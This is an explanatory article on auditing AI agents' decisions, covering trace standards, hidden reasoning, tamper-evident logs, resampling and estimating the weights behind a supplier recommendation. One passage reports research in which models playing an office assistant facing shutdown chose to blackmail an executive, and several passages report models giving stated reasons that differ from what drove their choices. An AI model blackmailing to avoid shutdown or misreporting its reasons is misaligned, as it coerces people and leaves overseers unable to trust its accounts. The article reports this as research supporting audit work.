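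By default, those six spans would not include the name of any supplier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that logging software should leave out instructions, messages and model outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional. The default trace would still contain the model's name and settings, the names of the tools, the duration of each step and the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Engineers mostly use such traces to find out why an agent was slow or expensive, and these details are enough for that, but they reveal almost nothing about the agent's choice of supplier.

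Turning on content capture adds the three offers, the warranty terms and the final message. Even then, there is no standard field for alternatives, criteria or weights. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists 50 fields, and only three come close:

- One holds retrieved documents with a relevance score for each. The score comes from the search system, so it indicates how well an offer matched the query and not how the model rated the supplier.
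- Another gives the number of candidate responses requested from the model. Three candidate responses could all recommend A.
- A third holds an explanation of an evaluation score. An evaluator writes it to grade the agent's output, so it isn't the agent's reason for the choice.

The standard is also unfinished. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, that they still had "Development" status, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. By then the conventions included a "plan" operation for agents. A plan span would show when an agent was planning, but the conventions do not expose the model's private reasoning.

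An implementer can work around the gap by adding custom fields for the candidate set and the ratings. Other companies' tools will not be able to interpret those fields, though, so an auditor comparing two agents will have to translate one agent's fields into the other's.

### Guidance on rejected options

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, sets out four tiers of logging in *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of its AI governance framework. Tier 0 keeps little beyond basic security events. Tier 1 logs inputs, tool calls and outcomes, so engineers can reproduce what happened but may not know why. Tier 2 adds the reasons the agent writes before each tool call, and Tier 3 adds the complete context, detailed documentation of the reasoning and protection against tampering. A firm chooses a tier for each use and documents the risk analysis behind its choice. FINOS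 considers Tiers 0 and 1 insufficient for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

In its guidance on implementing the upper tiers, FINOS asks firms to document why the agent selected particular tools and "why alternatives were rejected". These records would explain why the agent searched the supplier database and not the web. For the decision itself, firms should document the rejected alternatives only "when possible". FINOS also asks for confidence levels and any trade-offs the agent considered. It doesn't ask for a weight on each criterion or define a data format, so two firms could follow the guidance and produce records with little in common.

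The Tier 2 timing rule is useful because an agent that has to log its reasons before it places an order can't tailor them to the outcome. However, it can still construct those reasons after it has decided.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) proposes keeping records of whether a system allowed or refused an agent's request to act. Suppose the agent tries to order from supplier C and the company's payment system blocks the order because it exceeds a spending limit. Most logs record only what happened, so the blocked order might leave no trace. Under the proposal, the payment system would sign and keep a record of the refusal. It would not record the agent's preference for supplier A over supplier B, because the agent never asked for permission to order from B.

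The proposal also has no official standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The author submitted it as an individual on 13 August 2026, for information only, and it expires on 14 February 2027. It is meant as input to a proposed working group on auditing agents. The request for a meeting about that group, IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists a data model for records as one of the things needed. A future standard could therefore include fields for alternatives and criteria, but an implementer who needs those fields now has to design them.

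### How much of the reasoning customers can see

The main commercial providers don't release the full chain of thought, the part of the trace where a model may compare the suppliers at length before it recommends one. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model. The newer models return an empty field by default, so an operator who wants summaries in its decision records has to turn them on beforehand.

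OpenAI similarly gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning on request but does not expose the raw text, according to the edition of *Reasoning models* written for GPT-5.5. Google took the same approach in 2025, when it began offering developers summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning.

Anthropic used to give customers more access to its models' reasoning. Its earlier guide, *Extended thinking*, says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning and that customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models could contact the sales team. Customers can still get the complete text from some models they run themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw reasoning of the company's downloadable models, but says its hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

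The providers give only short reasons for withholding the text. Anthropic refers to "preventing misuse". OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses the older models o3 and o4-mini, cites "safety". When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it also cited competitive advantage, and a rival could use the raw reasoning to train its own model. These are reasons not to publish the text or give it to every customer, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse a regulator or an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential.

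OpenAI's guide does not specify how long the company keeps hidden reasoning. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to store can request the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with their next request. Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, even when the readable field is empty. An operator can save these copies in the decision record, but it would need the provider to decrypt them. An operator that may need the text later should therefore have its contract specify how long the provider can decrypt old copies and for whom it will do so.

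Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer isn't a reliable way around this. Anthropic warns that such a request may be refused on several current models as "reasoning extraction". Asking for a table of options and ratings is a more modest request, but an operator should check that its wording doesn't trigger refusals. The table would still be a rationale written for the reader, not a copy of the model's reasoning.

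FINOS concludes that firms using models with hidden reasoning can't fully reach Tier 3 and should document this limitation. An auditor of such a model mainly loses leads to investigate, since even the raw text would not have settled why the agent chose A. For example, if the chain of thought mentions in passing that A was at the top of the list, a summary may well omit it, and the auditor may never think to test whether the order of the list affected the choice.

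### Making later edits visible

The operator usually holds the trace and may have reasons to change it. If supplier B complains, someone at the company could lower B's reliability rating in the log to make the choice of A look better. A hash-chained log makes such a change detectable.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, here called a fingerprint. The same data always produces the same fingerprint, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly construct different data that matches it. For each new entry, the software combines the entry with the previous entry's fingerprint and computes a new one:

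fingerprintₙ = hash(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search returned offers from A, B and C | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | Model rated B's reliability 5 | 3f9a | b21c |
| 3 | Model recommended A | b21c | 8e47 |

Suppose an employee changes the rating in entry 2 from 5 to 3. An auditor who recomputes that entry's fingerprint gets 60d5, which doesn't match the stored b21c. The employee could replace b21c with 60d5, but entry 3 still contains b21c as entry 2's fingerprint. Updating entry 3 to match changes its own fingerprint from 8e47 to, say, 19fe.

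Entry 3 is the last one here, so the employee's false log is now consistent. A hash chain is therefore little use if one party controls all of it. Somebody else needs a copy of the latest fingerprint, which the operator could send to its auditor every evening. If the auditor holds 8e47 and the log now ends in 19fe, the change is obvious. *PALA-1 Audit Records* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026), another Internet-Draft, describes publishing the latest fingerprint through an outside transparency service. FINOS similarly recommends records that an auditor can verify without special access to the provider's systems.

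A chain with an outside witness proves that nobody has altered the covered entries since the witness received the fingerprint. It doesn't protect them before then, so an operator that sends fingerprints once a day has up to a day to rewrite new entries. It also can't reveal events the software never logged.

The chain also doesn't prove that the decision came before the action. Bradley B points out that a chain can't show whether its records were made before or after an event outside it. A company could order from A in the morning and log its reasons in the afternoon, and every fingerprint would still be correct. One of the draft's remedies is to make the action depend on the record. When the software stores the decision, it generates an unpredictable code that works only once and expires after a stated time. The ordering system refuses any order without the code, and the code goes into the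 record of the order. An auditor can then tell, without trusting either system's clock, that the decision record existed before the order.

These measures don't ensure that the agent's stated reasons are true. If the agent chose A because it was first in the list, but wrote that it chose A for its reliability, the chain will preserve the false explanation exactly as written. Operators may be tempted to advertise a rationale as "cryptographically verified" even though the cryptography verifies only its wording.

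### What to store and for how long

For any recommendation that someone might challenge, the operator should store the full context of each model call, the complete tool results and the final message. Storing only the search query isn't enough, because the supplier may change its offer before an auditor repeats the search. The trace should also include the exact model version that responded, which can be more specific than the name the software requested, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs. Without these, an auditor can't properly resample the decision. Providers withdraw old models, so an operator that expects disputes should do some of the resampling early.

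Ordinary monitoring tools can unintentionally undermine this. The OpenTelemetry conventions let logging software shorten long messages, which could remove supplier C's offer from a trace that otherwise looks complete. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. This works well for measuring average speed, but a discarded trace may be the one supplier B asks about. The conventions provide for a separate upload step that should run whether or not the system keeps the trace, and an operator can use it to save every decision.

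Personal data makes full storage riskier. A supplier's offer contains little of it, while a loan application may contain a salary, an address and a medical reason for missed payments. OpenTelemetry describes three options: record no content (the default), record it in the trace, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace. Recording content in the trace suits test systems and cases where the storage meets privacy rules. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or large volumes. This also lets the operator give engineers access to the timings without showing them applicants' salaries.

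Separate storage also helps when a person has a right to have their data deleted. Deleting an application stored in a hash chain breaks the chain, but if the chain contains only the application's fingerprint, the operator can delete the text and still verify the chain. However, anyone with the fingerprint could use it to test guesses about the text, and details such as a salary are easy to guess. The software should therefore add a long random value to the text before computing the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the text.

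Removing names and other personal details before storage reduces the harm from a leak, but it can also remove evidence. An auditor who suspects that a lending agent reacts to applicants' names can't check this if the traces omit them. The auditor could rerun the cases with invented names, but this would test the agent's general behaviour without recreating the original decision. For loans, a full copy with strict access control and a fixed deletion date is better than a redacted copy that the lender keeps indefinitely.

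The law sets minimum retention periods for some uses, such as six months under the AI Act and three years in Colorado. Beyond those minimums, operators should keep records for as long as someone could realistically contest the decision and no longer, because each additional year of records gives a thief more to steal. FINOS accepts that keeping almost nothing can be right for low-stakes work under human supervision, where the harm from a leak would outweigh the benefit of an audit.

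Storage space is rarely the main expense. Suppose the three model calls in the supplier example have contexts of 4,000, 10,000 and 14,000 tokens. Each call repeats the earlier text, so saving all three in full takes 28,000 tokens, or about 112 kilobytes at four characters per token. A million such recommendations would take roughly 112 gigabytes. The operator could halve that by saving only the text added at each call. Commercial monitoring services may charge much more than disk space costs, which is another reason to store the content separately.

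Having an agent write explanations that it would not otherwise produce usually costs more, and FINOS warns that Tier 2 increases token costs for this reason. By contrast, Anthropic doesn't charge for the tokens in reasoning summaries, and it charges for the full hidden reasoning whether or not the customer sees any of it. Leaving the field empty makes responses start sooner but saves no money, so an operator that needs decision records has little reason to keep the default.

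## Recording the alternatives an agent rejected

The standard trace formats have no field for rejected options, so anyone building a decision record has to add one and decide what belongs in it. The obvious label, "alternatives considered", can refer to any of four lists.

| The option counts as considered because... | How to capture it | Can the model invent an entry? |
|---|---|---|
| a search or other tool returned it | Log the tool's full result | No |
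| the chain of thought names it | Save the raw text, if the provider returns it | Yes |
| the model picks it on other runs | Resample and count | Not the count, though a run can name a supplier that doesn't exist |
| the model lists it when someone asks afterwards | Save the question and the reply | Yes |

A tool result is the most solid of these lists, but it shows only that the option was in front of the model.

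An option named in the chain of thought seems closer to what people mean by an option the model considered. But a model can go on discussing options after it has effectively chosen. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one of OpenAI's downloadable models navigate a small maze by choosing left, right, up or down at each step. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced an immediate answer. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model openly committed to a move in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A move it first discussed after its preference had settled was probably no longer a serious option.

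A model can settle on a choice even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes detect a model's decision to call a tool from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Mazes and tool calls are very different from procurement, but anyone who copies options out of a chain of thought should at least note where in the text each one appears.

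Asking the model afterwards what it rejected takes the least effort but is the least reliable method. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked models to summarise every answer they might give to a factual question, then compared the summaries with the answers the models gave on repeated runs. For 36% of questions, one large model's summary listed several possible answers even though its repeated answers all agreed. Sampling the model 10 or 20 times and then asking it to summarise the results worked better, and an operator could fill an "alternatives" field the same way.

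Asking an agent what would have made it choose a rejected option is no safer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could say which changes to the input would have changed their answers. It found that models could easily name a change large enough to work, but were poor at finding a small one that did.

### Who fills in the field

A field called "alternatives" can hold very different things in different products. In Agno, a framework for building agents, the model fills in the field by calling a tool named log_decision and judges which decisions are significant enough to log, according to Agno's *Decision Log*. The log doesn't automatically record tool calls, so developers need separate tracing for those. Agno's *Decision Logs*, an example program, confirms that no automatic process extracts decisions the model didn't log. An entry therefore contains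 whatever the model wrote, which may include options it made up. Agno also adds recent decisions and their reasons to the model's instructions, so an invented reason could influence later choices.

Bernstein distributes programming tasks among agents. Its *Decision log* covers choices such as which model should receive a task, and each entry stores the winner with its score and each alternative with a score and a reason. Ordinary code assigns the tasks, and according to *Why Deterministic Orchestration*, the scheduling loop never calls a language model. An operator can switch the log off without changing the routing. These entries are much better evidence than a model's recollection, but they cover only choices that code makes. They can show why one model got a task and another didn't, but not which solutions the chosen model considered while doing it.

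*ADR-142*, a design note for the content management system TYPO3, describes a similar design for choosing between models. The software can give a reason for every active model it didn't choose, and it prevents a high score from overriding a hard constraint. A decision record should also distinguish options that broke a rule from options that scored lower, because the two reasons for rejection call for different objections.

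Sometimes the developer decides how the field is filled in. In Operad's *Decisions*, the calling program supplies each rejected action and a free-text reason, but no score. The reason could come from a rule in the program or from a model that generated it after the decision, so an auditor has to read the code that writes the field to find out which.

### The supplier that never reached the scoring step

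Even an accurate record of the scoring step can omit the best option. Suppose there was a fourth supplier, D, with ratings of 8 for price, 8 for reliability and 7 for warranty. Under the same weights, D's total is 4.0 + 2.4 + 1.4 = 7.8, half a point more than A's. D lost its place before the agent scored anyone:

| Step | Rule | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | Sells the part | none | 11 suppliers |
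| Insurance check | Has a valid certificate | 4 suppliers | 7 suppliers |
| Delivery check | Delivers within 14 days | 3 suppliers | A, B, C, D |
| Result limit | First three, sorted by past orders | D | A, B, C |
| Scoring | Highest total wins | B, C | A |

If an agent drops option D before scoring, a record that starts at the scoring step shows only that A scored higher than B and C. Every figure is correct, but readers have no reason to ask about D.

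To prevent this, the software should log the options that enter and leave every step that shortens the list. For each option it removes, it should also log the rule, the rule's version and the value that triggered it ("delivery: 19 days"). Some of these steps don't look like decisions, such as checking access permissions, removing duplicates and cutting text to fit the model's context. Result limits need particular attention because they remove options regardless of whether they are suitable. D had no past orders with the company, so the sorting rule put it last and the result limit removed it. This favoured existing suppliers, although the buyer never chose to favour them.

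The log also needs the query, which standard traces omit by default. The query includes the limit of three, so without it an auditor couldn't tell why D was missing. In the terms of *Auditable Agents* (2026), a log without the query would cover the search, but nobody could reconstruct the search from it.

A full log shows that D dropped out, but it can't show whether D would have won, because nobody rated D. The operator needs to keep D's offer as it stood that day so that an auditor can rate it later. If a model assigns the ratings, the auditor should have it rate all four suppliers together, since seeing D's offer might change its rating of A.

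*Brain API* proposes this kind of log. Its records list the candidates before and after a set of policy rules is applied, along with the rule that eliminated each rejected candidate. In its example, a system looking for a program to summarise a dataset rejects one because its trust level is too low and another because it would break the rules on where the data may go. In tests on a public library of policies, the prototype matched the library's verdicts in all 42 cases it could encode. But it could express only 28 of the 49 policies, and the tests did not cover ranking or how the system found its first candidates. The evidence therefore supports using this design to record why a rule excluded a supplier, but not yet to record why one supplier ranked below another.

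Sometimes the model itself shortens the list, for example by opening only three of eight search results, and there is no rule to log. The trace can record that five were left unopened, but any reason for this is only the model's own account. The list should therefore label the source of each entry, like the rest of the decision record. The "decision receipt" proposed in *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) also separates preferences the customer supplied from the agent's inferences. These labels would help a broker show that it had considered reasonably available alternatives, as its regulator expects.

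### Counting what the agent picks on other runs

The candidate log shows which options were available, but not which ones the agent might actually have chosen. Resampling can estimate that. Suppose an auditor has the agent handle the buyer's request 100 times, with the same model version and settings. A wins 62 runs, B wins 31, D wins 7 and C wins none. With 95% confidence, the margin of error for A's share is:

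margin = 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.095

A's share is 62%, give or take about 9.5 points. Halving that margin would take 400 runs instead of 100. D's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. The agent might still pick C occasionally, even though it never did in these runs, because an option with a 1% chance of being picked has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

D can win some of these runs because the auditor restarted the whole task, including the database search. The model requested three results in most runs, but in a few it requested ten and D appeared. Variation like this is common. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical tasks and scored agents 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for giving those tools the same arguments. The differences in arguments had no detectable effect on success in those tests,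 but in the supplier case the number of results requested determines whether the agent sees D.

If the auditor instead saved the context of the final model call and repeated only that call, D could not win fairly, because the context contains only the offers from A, B and C. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested the final step separately. Their agents interviewed simulated patients and then gave a diagnosis, in cases that the same agent sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The researchers kept each interview fixed and regenerated the diagnosis 10 times. With three older models, all 10 diagnoses received the same grade in only 40% to 61% of interviews, but with GPT-5.6-Terra the figure was 95%. (The grades were only "correct" or "incorrect", so two different wrong diagnoses counted as agreement.)

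Terra still gave both right and wrong diagnoses across different interviews of the same patient. What it had asked and learned mostly determined its choice, not the final step. An auditor who resampled only that step would conclude that the agent had almost no alternatives, when it had ruled them out earlier. Rerunning the search as well is therefore especially important for consistent models.

Rerunning a whole task is harder than repeating one model call, because the agent's tools may have real effects, such as placing an order. The auditor needs a copy of the supplier database from the day of the original run and a simulated ordering system. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) shows how to build such a setup. The researchers saved the state of the environment at 1,036 decision points and made a separate copy for each type of action the agent could legally take. In each copy, they forced the agent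 to take that action next, then let it finish the task freely. This shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but not how often it would have done so.

A high share also doesn't prove that a choice is good. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs and found that identical inputs produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. Consistent behaviour was generally associated with correct answers, but on hard tasks, 52 of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently ended in a wrong answer.

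### Restarting from the middle of the text

An auditor can also restart the model partway through its own text to find where an alternative became unlikely. In an early study, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They went through one finished answer token by token. Wherever the model had at least a 5% chance of writing a different token, they substituted that token, generated 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. They could then plot how likely each final answer was at every point in the text.

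One question required the model to identify an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until around the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". After that, almost every continuation ended with the wrong actress, Mia Sara. Someone who measured the model's confidence only at the end would have found near certainty and no sign of a rival answer.

Bigelow and colleagues ran the analysis on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for keeping track of a coin to 63% for joining the last letters of four names, and was 43% for multiple-choice exam questions. The method used about a million tokens per answer, which is too many for a routine check.

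In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) worked with whole sentences instead of tokens. They cut off a chain of thought just before a sentence, had the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the outcomes with and without that sentence. Models often make the same point again later, so the researchers kept regenerating until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the text, and counted how many attempts this took.

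In Macar and colleagues' main test, four models played an office assistant that was about to be shut down and had found compromising emails about the executive responsible. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought from each model that ended in blackmail. Removing sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts and hardly changed the outcomes. Sentences in which the model planned what to do had more effect. The stated motive therefore seems to have contributed little to the choice, although the researchers don't rule out that a motive influenced it without appearing in the text.

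In a second test, closer to an ordinary business decision, the model Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job, using eight résumés on which its answers varied. Its remarks that an applicant was too senior pushed it towards rejection, and remarks about irrelevant strengths, such as speaking Spanish, often did too. When the researchers changed the applicants' names, the model made somewhat different remarks about apparently Black women than about apparently White men. On average, these differences accounted for about 78% of the names' effect on its decisions, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Chains of thought virtually never mention such biases, so reading a single one is unlikely to reveal them.

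An auditor could use the same method on supplier B by cutting the agent's chain of thought just before it first discusses B, regenerating the rest until B stays out of the discussion, and checking whether A wins more often. If A's share stays the same, the passage about B probably made no difference, even if it sounds thoughtful. The auditor should let the model write the replacement sentences, because Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions had small and unstable effects, while sentences the model generated in context sometimes eliminated blackmail completely. The method needs the raw chain of thought, so for most commercial models only the provider can use it.

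### Incomplete lists, long lists and single decisions

The supplier database has a fixed number of entries, but many tasks have no complete list of options. If a manager asks an agent how to cut purchasing costs, the agent might suggest renegotiating with A, combining orders or buying less. No log can contain every proposal the agent could have made, but rerunning the agent can indicate how much is missing. If 5 proposals appear exactly once in 100 runs, about 5% of further runs will produce a new proposal, according to a standard statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate. The result depends on how the analyst groups the answers, since "renegotiate with A" and "ask A for a discount" could count as one proposal or two. For open-ended tasks, the operator should state in the record that the list is incomplete and explain how they compiled it.

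If the record names all 10 suppliers that lost, the reader may not notice that only D and B were serious rivals. An operator could also make A look better by listing weak competitors. Bernstein limits its list of alternatives to a fixed maximum so that a fault can't fill the disk, but its documentation doesn't specify which entries it keeps. An implementer should sort by score before cutting the list, or the closest rival could be dropped. The stored record can hold every alternative, while the buyer's version starts with those that came close on score, won a noticeable share of reruns, or dropped out because of a limit rather than a requirement.

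The model may also weigh options in a long list unequally because of their position. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), being listed first raised a product's chance of selection by 90 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered it by 35 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.1% of the time when it was listed eighth and about seven times as often when it was listed first. These are older models, but logging the order of the list and shuffling it in some of the reruns is an easy remedy. Otherwise, a supplier may look like a rejected alternative when its position gave it little chance of being chosen.

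Reruns show only how often an agent tends to choose each option. If it chooses A in 62 of 100 reruns, that doesn't mean the original run nearly chose B. An operator who has the original chain of thought can learn more by restarting the agent from points within it. If the agent chooses A in 98 of 100 runs restarted from the midpoint, the original run probably ruled out B in the first half, and an auditor can examine those paragraphs. These restarts still show only what usually follows from that text.

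Cost limits how often anyone will resample a decision. The three model calls in the supplier example read 28,000 tokens in total, so 100 full reruns would read about 2.8 million. That is reasonable for a disputed contract or a sample of loan refusals, but not for routine purchases such as printer paper. An operator can log the candidate set for every decision and resample only those that someone challenges. The results should go in a separate field, with the date, the number of runs and the point where they restarted, so that nobody mistakes "B won 31 of 100 reruns" for something the agent considered at the time.

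## Finding the weights behind a recommendation

Rerunning the same request shows how often the agent picks supplier B, but not why it picks A more often, because the offers never change. To learn how much price, reliability and warranty counted, the buyer can ask the agent for its stated weights, which takes one more message, or have an analyst vary the offers and estimate revealed weights from many choices. In studies that compared the two, revealed weights usually described a model's choices better, but they take far more work to obtain and can also be misleading.

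### From choices to weights

An auditor could rate each offer low, medium or high on every criterion, with "high" always meaning better for the buyer, so that a high rating for price means a cheap offer. The auditor would then generate several hundred pairs of offers with random ratings and have the agent choose between them. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. For offers A and B, the formula is:

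logit P(choose A) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃

Each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on one criterion, from −2 to +2, and each b is that criterion's revealed weight. The logit of a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 when A and B are equally likely to win and positive when A is more likely to win. The constant b₀ measures any preference for the offer shown as A that the criteria don't explain.

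Suppose the auditor finds that b₀ is 0 and the weights are 0.4 for price, 1.2 for reliability and 0.3 for warranty. In the original request, A was one level worse than B on price, two levels better on reliability and one level better on warranty.

| Criterion | Revealed weight | A's level minus B's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Reliability | 1.2 | +2 | +2.4 |
| Warranty | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |
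| Total | | | +2.3 |

A total of 2.3 gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2.3), or about 91%. Reliability contributed most in A's favour, so it drove this choice even if the agent gives another reason. If B had been as reliable as A, the total would have been −0.1 and A's chance about 48%. If the warranties had been equal, A's chance would have been 88%.

The driver of a choice isn't always the criterion with the largest weight. In its original table, the agent gave price the largest weight, 0.5. But price counted against A, so even under those stated weights the driver would be reliability. "What matters most to you?" and "Why did you choose A?" can have different correct answers, so a disclosure form should include both questions.

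To compare the revealed weights with the stated ones, the auditor can divide each revealed weight by their total, 1.9. This gives 0.21 for price, 0.63 for reliability and 0.16 for warranty, against the agent's stated 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These proportions show the relative importance of the three criteria. The overall size of the revealed weights shows only how consistently the agent follows them, since doubling all three would raise A's chance from 91% to 99% without changing the proportions.

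### Reporting weights that nobody could guess

It is hard to test whether a model can report its weights, because a model that says it cares about price may be guessing correctly from what most buyers care about. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom repeatedly made one kind of choice between two options. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. For each decision-maker, the options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

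They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained them further) on 50 example choices for each decision-maker, which never included the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per decision-maker, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

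In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute and averaged 10 answers. The reported weights correlated with the revealed ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

Plunkett and colleagues also trained the models to report better. They showed each model the correct weights for half the decision-makers and tested it on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. For 100 new decision-makers, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is the most useful result for an operator, because a procurement agent's weights normally come from general training and not from an experiment.

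However, if weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that always got the direction right but picked the size at random would score a correlation of 0.75 on average. The directions were random here, so getting them right was still an achievement. But a buyer already knows that the agent prefers cheaper offers. The buyer wants to know how strongly, and the correlations don't show how accurate the sizes were.

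Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to describe their preferences as a side effect of teaching them to choose. If so, later training could change how a model chooses without changing how it describes its choices, and an operator would need to test the reports again.

Anyone repeating the test should keep the choice and the question in separate conversations. Otherwise the model can read its earlier choice and infer weights from it, as an outside observer would. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which applies a similar design to Qwen3, also separates the two.

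### Naming the deciding criterion

Someone refused a loan usually cares more about what decided their own case than about the lender's general weights. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models can name the deciding factor. They used four small models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each in one setting with little or no thinking before the answer and another with more. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and was better than the other option on at least one.

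Each theme had 400 problems for fitting the regression and 100 for testing it. The researchers showed the model each problem in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and swapped the A and B labels, and sampled each version three times. That gave 4,800 choices for fitting and 1,200 for testing per theme and model setting. The model had to write "A" or "B" and then name the most important attribute. In settings where it wrote no reasoning first, naming the attribute after the choice could not influence that choice.

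The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices in the test problems. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally predicted 69.2%, so the models clearly had priorities of their own. But the attribute a model named matched the driver from the regression in only 61.0% of cases.

That figure probably makes the models look worse than they were. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that most favoured the option the regression predicted, even when the model picked the other one. That happened in about one in five cases, and in those a model that gave a sensible reason for its actual choice would almost always count as wrong. If all the matches came from the correctly predicted cases, agreement in those cases was about 76%. But this definition doesn't explain all the disagreement. In a further test with six attributes, on plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, the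 researchers defined the driver by the model's actual choice, and agreement was still only 64.4% for GPT-5-mini and 56.0% for Qwen3-14B.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from cases where two reasons contributed almost equally. If reliability contributes 1.2 to a choice and warranty 1.1, an agent that names warranty is hardly wrong. Freedman and Toni measured the gap between the two largest contributions in favour of the chosen option. The model and the regression disagreed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Giving both leading reasons in a notice when they are nearly equal would avoid many of these disagreements. But even at an 11% rate, a lender that refuses thousands of people would give many of them the wrong reason.

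The regression could also have been wrong about which attribute most influenced the choice. To check, the researchers tested 314 cases in which the regression and the model identified different attributes. Deleting the attribute the regression had picked changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options gave similar results (59.6% and 30.6%). The regression was therefore more reliable in these cases, but the attribute the model named often mattered too.

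Freedman and Toni also asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1. These scores varied less between repeats, but the top-scoring attribute matched the driver only 61.3% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume an agent's explanation is accurate just because the agent repeats it.

On every theme, three of the four models more often named the attribute that drove their recommendation when they used the thinking setting, and GPT-5-mini reached 85% on policies. Ministral got worse, though its two settings were separately trained versions of the model. The percentages may not apply to a current agent, because none of the four models is close to the strongest models of late 2026, and none of them searched for anything or read real documents in the test.

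### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Weights can also apply to mistakes. A doctor who fears missing a disease will order further tests at a lower probability of disease than one who mainly fears false alarms. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how models weigh these errors. The models read patient descriptions and diagnosed a condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic in infants.

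Choices alone don't reveal the costs, because a model may defer either from fear of an error or because it is unsure of the facts. The researchers therefore asked separately how probable the condition was. Suppose a model puts the chance of heart disease at 20% and treats a false alarm as costing 1, a missed case 5 and a deferral 0.5. Its expected costs are:

- diagnose the disease: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
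- rule it out: 0.2 × 5 = 1.0
- defer: 0.5

The model should defer. If the penalty for a missed case were only 2, ruling out the disease would have an expected penalty of 0.4 and become the best choice. Yamin and colleagues used a three-action version of the logistic formula to search for the penalties that best explained each model's decisions. As with the supplier weights, only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful.

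They also asked the models for the costs directly, first in general and then for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs implied the model's actual decision.

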